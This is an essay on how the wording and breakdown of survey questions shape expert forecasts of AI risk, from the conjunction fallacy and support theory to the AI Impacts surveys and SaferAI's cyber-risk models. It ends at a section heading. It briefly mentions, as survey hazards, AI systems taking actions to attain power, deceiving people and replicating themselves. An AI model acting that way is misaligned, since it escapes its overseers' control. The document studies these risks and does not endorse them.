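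People seem to give more consistent forecasts when they are asked about an outcome and one of its causes together. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same respondents about a global catastrophe related to AI and about one from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 10% for the first by 2100 and 15% for the second. The institute also divided each respondent's AI-related probability by their probability for any cause, and the median ratio was 67%. The medians are coherent, but some respondents may still have contradicted themselves. Coherence is also weak evidence of accuracy, since anyone who sees both questions can give the narrower one a lower probability.

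### Why a named cause can make an outcome seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a much stronger version of the loss-of-control result among 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

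This is the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. A suspension of relations is hard to imagine without a stated reason, and an invasion supplies one. The forecasters apparently judged how coherent the story was rather than how many possible futures it covered.

Another pair of questions in the same paper is even closer to asking about a harm "resulting from" something. Students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, or of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. Their average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake, even though the second question excluded every other cause and almost the whole continent.

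Tversky and Kahneman had already studied why causes have this influence in *Causal Schemas in Judgments Under Uncertainty* (1980). They asked people whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two probabilities are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations. Of 165 respondents, 75 said they were equal, 69 said the first was more probable, and 21 said the second was. People find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause, and they mistake this ease for a higher probability.

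For AI hazards, "How likely is serious damage if a system can replicate itself?" runs from cause to effect. "If serious damage occurs, how likely is it that a self-replicating system existed?" runs the other way. The laws of probability connect them:

P(H|C) P(C) = P(C|H) P(H).

In the worked case, the expert's first three answers imply that P(C|H) is 0.12 / 0.132, or about 91%. An expert who finds it absurd that nine in ten such disasters would happen in a world with self-replicating AI has a reason to revise the other numbers. Asking for P(C|H) directly is therefore a useful extra check, even if it is harder to answer.

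The same paper contains evidence in favour of causal wording. In one problem, a witness says that the taxi in a night-time accident was blue. The witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the city's taxis are green and only 15% are blue. The probability that the taxi was blue is 41%, yet most people answer 80% and ignore how rare blue taxis are. In another version, the two companies have equally many taxis, but green ones cause 85% of the accidents. The calculation is the same, but people now give some weight to the 85%, because they infer from it that the green company's drivers are careless. An expert may similarly ignore a general statistic about AI incidents until someone explains how it relates to their causes.

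### What happens when a question lists the causes

Organisers can also list many causes instead of naming one. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Theirs was for a car that won't start, and the full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

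People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism and showed the tree to a second group. The full-tree group had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put 14% there. It assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a further experiment, professional mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing causes.

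An AI risk questionnaire with branches for cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control could have the same defect. Adding a branch for "other causes" makes the list complete, but experts will probably give it too little weight. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that participants gave a group of causes more weight when it was presented as two branches instead of one, so an organiser who splits cyber-attacks into four types and leaves loss of control whole may make cyber-attacks look more important.

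Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that each description has a degree of *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where *s* is support. If A is a general description that includes the more specific possibilities A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

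s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality means that *unpacking* a description (listing what it includes) can increase its support, because the list reminds people of things they had not considered. The second means that total support can increase further when people judge each item separately.

Suppose an expert's support is 1 for "an AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe". The judged probability of a catastrophe is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. The organisers then ask separately about catastrophes from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and anything else, and the support for these adds up to 2. The probability rises to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%, although the expert has learned nothing new about AI. Unpacking "no catastrophe" has the opposite effect. If the organisers list several ways things could go well or only slightly badly, and this raises the support for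 "no catastrophe" to 12, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 12), or about 8%.

This second case may explain why AI Impacts got a lower mean when "extremely bad" was one of five outcomes. The other extinction questions mentioned only the catastrophe and left respondents to think of the alternatives themselves. Nobody has tested this explanation on the survey, and the two types of question also differed in other ways.

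Tversky and Koehler tested their theory by asking students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when it was divided into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones. Unpacking the categories in this way made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate, so an increase after unpacking does not show whether the more detailed question corrected an oversight or led to exaggeration.

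Specialists also show this effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave doctors a description of a patient with abdominal pain and a list of possible diagnoses. Some doctors saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others saw a list with three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" in the shorter list.

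### Where the effects shrink or reverse

The conjunction fallacy depends heavily on how people see the problem. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men in the sample belonged to each group, only about 25% did. Counts make it easier to see that one group is inside the other, which is a good reason to count imagined futures when discussing incoherent answers with an expert.

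Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman later disagreed about whether counts remove the fallacy altogether. Hertwig thought they would, and that some people had misread the word "and". The two designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published them in 2001. Some of the questions that asked for counts still produced the fallacy, and the two continued to disagree about what this meant. It would be unwise for an AI survey to rely on counts alone to prevent the fallacy.

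Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) gave the fault-tree result a less worrying interpretation. They argued that people redefine the remaining categories when someone removes a branch. A driver who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably file a loose cable under "battery". On this view, some failures that seem to be missing from "all other problems" have moved to a neighbouring branch. The same could happen with AI hazards, whose boundaries are less clear than those of car parts. If a list includes "deception" but not "sabotage", some experts will count sabotage as deception. Clear definitions should reduce this, but they won't help experts think of unlisted causes.

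Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) compared lists of typical and atypical examples. People judged death from disease less probable when the question mentioned a few uncommon diseases "or any other disease" than when it said only "disease", because the examples drew their attention to unlikely causes of death. This contradicts support theory, which predicts that a list should never reduce the estimate. Typical examples made little difference. A questionnaire that illustrates "loss of control" with a far-fetched scenario might therefore make experts judge loss of control less likely.

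Forecasting experience may not protect people from overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists imagined various futures for Canada and Japan. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures often added up to well over 100%. The specialists most open to different ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they were also the most affected, because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

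The participants in these experiments were students, drivers, doctors and political specialists. The results make it likely that naming a cause in the question also affects AI experts' answers, but the size of the effect could be quite different. The Istanbul forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one, while the mean for loss of control in the 2023 AI survey was only about 1.2 times the mean for the broader question.

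### When to ask about causes

Asking about causes should make answers more coherent when one expert estimates the likelihood of the condition and the harm with and without it, then compares the result with a direct answer. Asking about the condition alone is useful when an expert knows little about the harm. For example, a machine learning expert may know a lot about whether a model will soon be able to copy itself but very little about how much damage the copies would cause.

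A question about a harm from one named cause is riskier when asked alone, because the expert has no broader answer to compare it with and naming the cause makes the harm easier to imagine. Asking a different group about each cause and adding up the answers is worse still, because unpacking may inflate every estimate and the sum counts overlapping AI hazards more than once. Suppose that 6% of all possible futures end in a catastrophe involving replication, 5% in one involving deception, and 3% in one involving both. Adding the first two figures gives 11%, but only 8% of futures end in a catastrophe involving at least one of the two causes.

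Practitioners disagree about whether narrow questions produce better estimates. In an online discussion of a method that asks cybersecurity experts about individual steps of an attack, a commenter asked whether it would be more accurate to show the experts everything a new model can do and ask them directly for the median yearly risk. Jakub Krys replied that the detailed approach had produced better elicitation in his team's workshops, and cited what the experts had said about narrow questions. But he said that whether one can reliably combine the detailed answers into a figure for overall risk is a separate issue.

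The second issue, how errors compound across steps, is harder. Suppose an attack has six steps, each with a true probability of 50% once the previous step has succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds about 1.6% of the time. An expert who finds each step slightly too easy to imagine and answers 60% implies a total of 4.7%, which is nearly three times too high even though each answer looks reasonable. This is a good argument for asking about the outcome directly. But an expert who estimates the yearly risk directly has to do some version of the same calculation mentally, where nobody can inspect the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* favors the detailed approach on the grounds that the links between capabilities and risk are too complex to map directly. Deciding which approach is more accurate would require comparing both kinds of forecast for events whose outcomes are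 now known, and workshop experience can't replace that comparison.

Organisers can limit the number of causes they ask about by choosing those that would change the expert's forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions. They collected 75 and estimated how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In the worked case, the condition is worth asking about because learning that the self-replicating system exists would raise the expert's probability of serious damage from 13.2% to 30%, and learning that it does not would lower it to 2%. If the two figures were 14% and 13%, the question would lengthen the survey and the organisers would learn almost nothing about the harm from it.

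The order of the questions also matters, because an expert who has just spent half an hour on ways for AI to cause damage will probably answer a direct question about damage differently. Organisers who want to measure the effect of the wording can ask half the panel for the direct estimate first and the other half for the causes first. They can then compare the two halves' first answers, which come from people who have seen only one type of question, and use each expert's full set of answers to check for coherence. With a small panel, it makes more sense to ask everyone for the direct estimate first, record it, and let the experts revise it after they have worked through the causes.

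## Other effects of wording in surveys on AI

In the AI Impacts surveys, the average estimate of the risk of human extinction rose by a few percentage points when the question named loss of control as the cause. Other wording differences in those surveys moved forecasts by decades. In an experiment with college graduates, wording changed the estimated risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

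AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers email researchers who have published at leading machine learning venues (two in the first two rounds, six since then). In 2023 they offered each respondent $50, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. The survey took about 15 minutes, too little time for every question, so each respondent received a random selection. On many topics the organisers also randomly assigned respondents different wordings.

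### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Organisers can fix the year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by 2043?"), or fix the probability and ask for the year ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). Both answers are points on the same cumulative curve, so an expert who gives 2040 as the 50% date has to answer at least 50% for 2043.

AI Impacts gives half of its respondents what it calls *fixed-years* questions and the other half *fixed-probabilities* questions, and each person gets the same format throughout. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The fixed-years group estimated the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and usually 50 years.

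The best-known question in the survey is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered it. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities group estimated a 50% chance of it within 17 years, and the fixed-years group within 34 years.

The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two groups. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gives a smooth curve rising from zero towards 100%, and then averaged the curves. The result is 24 years rather than the midpoint of 17 and 34 because they averaged the probabilities for each year, not the dates.

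Fitting the curves may account for some of the gap. For this question, the last fixed year was 40 years ahead instead of the usual 50, a mistake from an earlier round that AI Impacts kept so the results would remain comparable. A respondent who answers 5%, 15% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years has not given a date for 50%, so the analysts get one by extending the fitted gamma curve. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, even if the respondent thinks there is a fair chance that such machines will never exist. In the other format, the respondent gives the 50% date directly.

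But the gap also appears where the analysts hardly need to extend the curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round of the survey, which had 352 respondents. It reports an effect of the format in all of the timing questions and in the pilot studies, although respondents expected most of the listed achievements within ten years.

One possible reason is that respondents take hints from the numbers in the question. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years may start with a low probability to leave room for higher ones. Someone asked when an event will be 90% likely has to name a date, and may hesitate to give one several centuries away. This is a guess, and it does not settle which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear answer in earlier research, so they averaged the two.

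Averaging is a sensible default if neither format has a better record, but it hides a disagreement that could matter. One group would tell a government planning for the next 20 years that such machines will more likely than not exist within that time, while the other would say they probably won't.

Changes between rounds are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because an error caused by the wording should affect both rounds similarly. The combined estimate in 2022 was 37 years, and a year later even the format that produced later dates gave only 34. Grace and colleagues estimate that, among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the wait until the 50% date shortened by about 12 years (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17 years).

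Results from repeated surveys can be compared only if the wording stays the same. Another team ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cites those changes as a limit on comparing the results.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked a smaller group about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and *full automation of labour* means this is true of every occupation. In both versions, respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

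If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's job, and the same goes for any other occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence:

F_tasks(t) ≤ F_occupations(t) for every year *t*.

It could come earlier, since people also do things that belong to no occupation. The answers break this rule by a wide margin in every round:

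| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The occupations question had 97 respondents in 2016 and 774 in 2023, so small samples don't explain the gap. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, which also reports that the survey's authors still don't know why the gap is so large. They think differences in definition and question format may be part of the reason. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses in that round, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. That could shift both dates, but it is a poor explanation for the gap, because the same kind of people answered both wordings.

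The gap between forecasts for full automation and high-level machine intelligence seems to be closing in years, but not relative to the length of the forecasts. In 2016 respondents put full automation 122 years away and high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio was 3.9 in 2023 (93 years against 24) and 4.1 in 2024 (74 against 18). The 2024 dates combine the two timing formats, so they don't show whether the difference between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions has also persisted.

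Some of the gap between 2047 and 2116 could again come from extending the curves. In the fixed-years format, nobody gave a probability for a date more than 50 years ahead, so the analysts had to extend many of the curves to reach 2116. The dates by which the probability reaches 10% depend less on the distant future, but they also differ, at 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

Grace and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that respondents don't see an occupation as a collection of tasks. If a "task" is something like closing a wound or reading a scan, a machine might do every such task and still be unable to organise a surgeon's working week, so the two dates can differ without contradiction. But this strains the meaning of "every task", because organising the week is also one of a surgeon's tasks.

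A second explanation is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The occupations group could include wars and economic collapse in its forecasts. But this would explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such disruption was fairly likely. If the tasks curve, which excludes disruption, reached 80% by 2116, lowering it to 50% would require a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents such machines for the rest of the period (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

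The occupations group also answered more questions before giving a date for automating all occupations. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs, and the tasks group had no such reminder. The effect would resemble that of unpacking "no catastrophe".

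Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The first survey gives some evidence against this. Its respondents expected the automation of AI research, which involves little physical work, to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Even the shortest estimate is far longer than the 45 years the tasks group gave for all tasks.

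The remaining suggestion is that some people considered adoption when answering, despite the instruction to think only of feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the survey's full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question's wording rules out that reading. If people who write about these forecasts misread the question, some of those who answered it in a few minutes probably did too. The misreading would also push answers in the right direction, towards later automation, because firms take time to adopt new machines and laws may forbid them to.

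No one has tested these explanations separately. The definition, the assumption about disruption and the earlier questions changed together, so the survey can't show how much each contributed.

AI Impacts also tried a third approach, which avoids naming a distant event. It asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. A researcher who thinks that five years covered a fifth of the distance would, at the same pace, have 20 years to go. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. This gives the earlier date only modest support, because each answer concerned a single area, whereas the date for "every task" depends on the slowest area. The calculation may also overestimate the time left, since it assumes a steady pace and 60% of respondents thought that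 progress in their area had sped up.

A reader who needs a single forecast can use AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which pools the two questions and recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range conveys the uncertainty better than a median year does. But pooling assumes that both groups were forecasting roughly the same thing. If half of the occupations group had adoption in mind rather than feasibility, the range mixes forecasts of two different events, and reporting the two questions separately would be clearer.

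Answers about concrete achievements changed less between surveys than answers about broad automation. From the 2022 round to the 2023 round, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Across 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, the average shift was one year. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the result is some reason to ask about a hazardous capability in terms of the specific things a system would have to do.

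### Eleven traits of AI systems in 2043

AI Impacts used only one wording for its question about the traits of AI systems in 2043, so nobody can measure how much the wording mattered. Some of the phrases could make a large difference, such as "at least some" state-of-the-art systems in the question and the answer labels, which ran from "very unlikely" (below 10%) to "very likely" (above 90%).

If there are ten such systems in 2043 and each independently has a 5% chance of taking actions to attain power, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A respondent who pictured a typical system would tick "very unlikely", while one who answered the question as worded would be on the border between "unlikely" and "even chance".

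Even with this low bar, "take actions to attain power" received the lowest ratings. 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently surprise humans. Respondents may have had quite different behaviour in mind when they rated the item on power, though. It is unclear from the phrase whether the system acts on instructions, so a program told to win a strategy game might qualify. A respondent thinking of an AI system seizing control of a country would give a far lower probability. Grace and colleagues describe the trait as arguably the most sinister on the list, and the low ratings suggest that many respondents read it that way.

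Two of the survey's questions about whether AI systems can explain themselves show that answers to differently worded questions are hard to compare. The median respondent saw an even chance that some systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", but thought it "unlikely" that users of typical systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. The difference could reflect optimism about the 15 years in between, but it could equally come from the change in wording between "some" systems and "typical" ones.

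### Percentages and example odds

The largest known effect of wording on estimates of AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. As part of their research on a forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude and were much lower when participants had seen example odds of other improbable events. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, such as the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

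Percentages are awkward for small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 50,000 chance has to write 0.002%, and many people will put 1% instead, which is 500 times too high. Examples of events with known probabilities help by showing how widely chances below 1% can vary. But if every example is a freak accident, people may conclude that the organisers consider extinction from AI similarly unlikely. Examples across the whole range, from a coin toss to a lightning strike, would teach the scale while hinting less at an expected answer.

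A change of this size mostly suggests that the participants had no firm probability in mind and were influenced by the wording of the question, so the lower figure is not necessarily the better one.

Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to some extent to the AI researchers they surveyed, but that expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought a lot about AI risks gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% among those who had thought about the subject little. They take this as a sign that further examples of risks would not make the estimates radically lower. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it. Thinking hard about AI is also different from comparing its risks with those of lightning.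 A direct test would be to show example odds to a random half of the researchers.

### Checks before and during a survey

Such a *split sample* is most informative when the versions differ in only one respect. Organisers who wanted to explain the gap between tasks and occupations could ask some respondents the occupations question without the earlier questions about particular jobs, and ask others the occupations question with the added assumption that science continues undisrupted. If the date moved from 2116 towards 2047 in only one of these groups, they would know which difference mattered.

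Split samples can also show that a change in wording has little effect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems. The 1,329 respondents' answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, so AI Impacts combined them.

Measuring the effect of wording requires large groups of respondents. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers about occupations in the fixed-probabilities format, they estimated a shift of about 38 years, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years. With a few hundred respondents or fewer, organisers could detect a gap of 70 years but would easily miss one of ten years.

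For questions about timing, organisers should use both formats and publish the result for each as well as the average. The fixed-years format also exposes some misunderstandings. In 2023, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell for later years, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Seven of them gave sets of answers that added up to exactly 100%, apparently because they were dividing the probability between periods. AI Impacts removed these answers. Respondents who made the same mistake but happened to give rising probabilities were harder to detect.

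Organisers can find many such problems earlier by piloting the questions with a few people from the target group, who explain what each question means and talk through their answers as they work them out. A tester who says "hospitals would never allow it" when asked about automating surgery is thinking about adoption. AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. It based its suggestions that people think of adoption or physical work partly on such testing.

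Piloting might also have helped with a question about the causes of AI progress. Respondents had to imagine that there had been only half as much of some input, such as funding or research effort, over the past decade, and estimate how much slower progress would have been. The organisers suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because far more of them answered 0% or 100% than expected.

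Improving a question from an earlier survey round makes the new answers harder to compare with the old ones. Organisers can avoid this by giving half of the respondents the old wording and half the new, as AI Impacts did for two questions in 2023. Answers to the old wording continue the series, and the difference between the halves shows how much the new wording changes the answers.

A panel of 20 specialists is too small to split for this purpose. Its organisers can instead ask every expert the timing question in both formats, with other questions in between, and follow up with the expert on any conflicting answers. To test the effect of example odds, they can record the expert's first estimate, then show a range of familiar risks and ask whether the estimate still seems right by comparison.

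## Building an estimate from causes

An expert who has no firm probability in mind for a harm may still have informed views about the steps that would lead to it. Organisers can ask about each step and calculate the probability of the harm from the answers. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI, suggest three steps: a dangerous capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Suppose an expert gives 40% for the capability, 25% for misuse if the capability exists, and 10% for harm if someone misuses it. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 1%.

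SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used experts to build much more detailed estimates of this kind. It started with cyber-attacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulating expert panels with language models, describes this as one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling.

### One step of an attack

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware once it had gained access to a large company's systems. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

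The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve. The organisers presented the tasks in order of difficulty, using Cybench's record of the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read about it and to write down, discuss and revise an estimate.

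Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Two of those seven had misunderstood the question, so the organisers left out their answers. The remaining estimates of the group's chance of success were 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The upper range is so wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that came to different conclusions. Averaging the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published gives these figures for the first four tasks, after discussion:

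| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve difficult puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. Each group had only two or three people left by the fourth task, so it is unclear whether the difference reflects a division among cybersecurity experts or just how the two conversations went. During the discussion, one member of group A raised an estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55%, close to the others' 60%.

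Group A's average estimate fell from the second task to the third, although an AI model that can solve a harder puzzle should also be able to solve an easier one. One member had left by then, but two of the remaining three lowered their estimates. One of them explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than the second but needed less creativity. That view is sensible, but it means solving time did not measure the kind of difficulty the experts cared about.

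The experts also wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or had done so once. Some said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them want to raise their estimate each time. More time and a more precise question would have helped with these problems. The groups would probably still have disagreed, because they had the same information about the puzzles but differed over its relevance. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help, and recommend tests closer to the real risk, such as measuring how well people do a task with and without AI.

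### A model of a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a fuller method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine types of attack. The new instructions answer one of the experts' earlier questions by specifying that an AI model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

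For each type of attack, SaferAI calculates the expected damage in a year:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 20 successful attacks and $10 million of damage a year. If AI increases each of the four factors by 30%, the damage nearly triples to about $28.6 million, because 1.3⁴ is about 2.86. Overestimating each factor by 30% would inflate the estimate by the same proportion.

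SaferAI splits the probability of success further, using a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue. A narrow step is easier to think about than a whole attack and easier to match with a benchmark. The breakdown can also show defenders where attackers most often fail. But an expert asked only whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, including by routes nobody has listed. Once the organisers specify the routes, the estimate leaves out any they missed. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

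SaferAI tries to balance these problems by splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it. It leaves out steps that would help an attacker but are not essential. It also keeps a step whole if data exist on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they succeed.

SaferAI first estimates each factor for attackers who get no significant help from AI, using incident reports, security companies' statistics and other published data. A cybersecurity expert then reviews the figures. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer with false ones and gave false reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviews can catch obvious errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, and an expert who recognises a wrong figure may not know the right one.

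The panel then estimates how each factor would change with AI models at five levels of capability. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one of the nine types of attack, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. With ten factors and five levels, each expert had up to 50 quantities to estimate. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The panel did all of this twice, so each expert gave up to 400 numbers. SaferAI puts the cost at about $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight types of attack, it used language models in place of experts.

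### From separate answers to a total

SaferAI combines the answers in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each point is an event or quantity and arrows lead from it to whatever depends on it. In these networks, arrows run from the benchmark score to the factors it affects, and from those factors to the total damage.

The calculation depends on how the steps relate to each other. If an attacker has to complete every step, the network multiplies the probabilities, each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. If either of two independent routes is enough and the attacker can try both, the probability of success is

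P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

If an attacker can try two independent routes that work 30% and 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 58%. If trying one route rules out the other, the attacker's chance is between 30% and 40%, depending on how likely they are to choose each.

Networks of this kind can include an extra term for routes that nobody has thought of. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that its list may be incomplete. If the listed routes gave attackers a 10% chance and the missing routes independently gave them 5%, the true figure would be 14.5%. Experts tend to give unlisted causes too little weight, so their estimate of the extra term might also be too low, but zero is certainly too low if any routes are missing.

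A simulation carries the experts' uncertainty about each factor through to the total. The computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for each factor from a curve fitted to that expert's best guess and range. It uses these values to calculate the damage, then repeats the process many times. Each round uses only one expert's values, so the simulation never combines one expert's very high estimate of the number of attackers with another's very low estimate of their chance of success.

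The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas an estimate of damage has no upper limit. Quantities therefore deserve particular attention when the organisers discuss the answers with the panel.

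For the ransom attacks, the human experts' answers implied a far greater increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' answers did, in places more than ten times as great. The average of the human results was above the middle half of the outcomes in the simulation, so a minority of very damaging outcomes must account for much of that average.

In seven of the nine types of attack, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI models of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, one of which was espionage by the most capable states. The lower estimates are weak evidence that AI would hinder these attackers, because they come from simulated experts. The simulated experts expected AI to cause some friction, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates without AI, which can reduce an average even when nothing about the attack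 has changed. SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

The network also shows how much each factor contributes to a change. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI compares the logarithms of their increases. If AI makes attackers 1.5 times as numerous and doubles their chance of success, the damage triples. The number of attackers accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 37%, of that increase, and the higher chance of success accounts for the other 63%. No single factor of the four was the main reason for the change in every type of attack.

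### Steps that succeed or fail together

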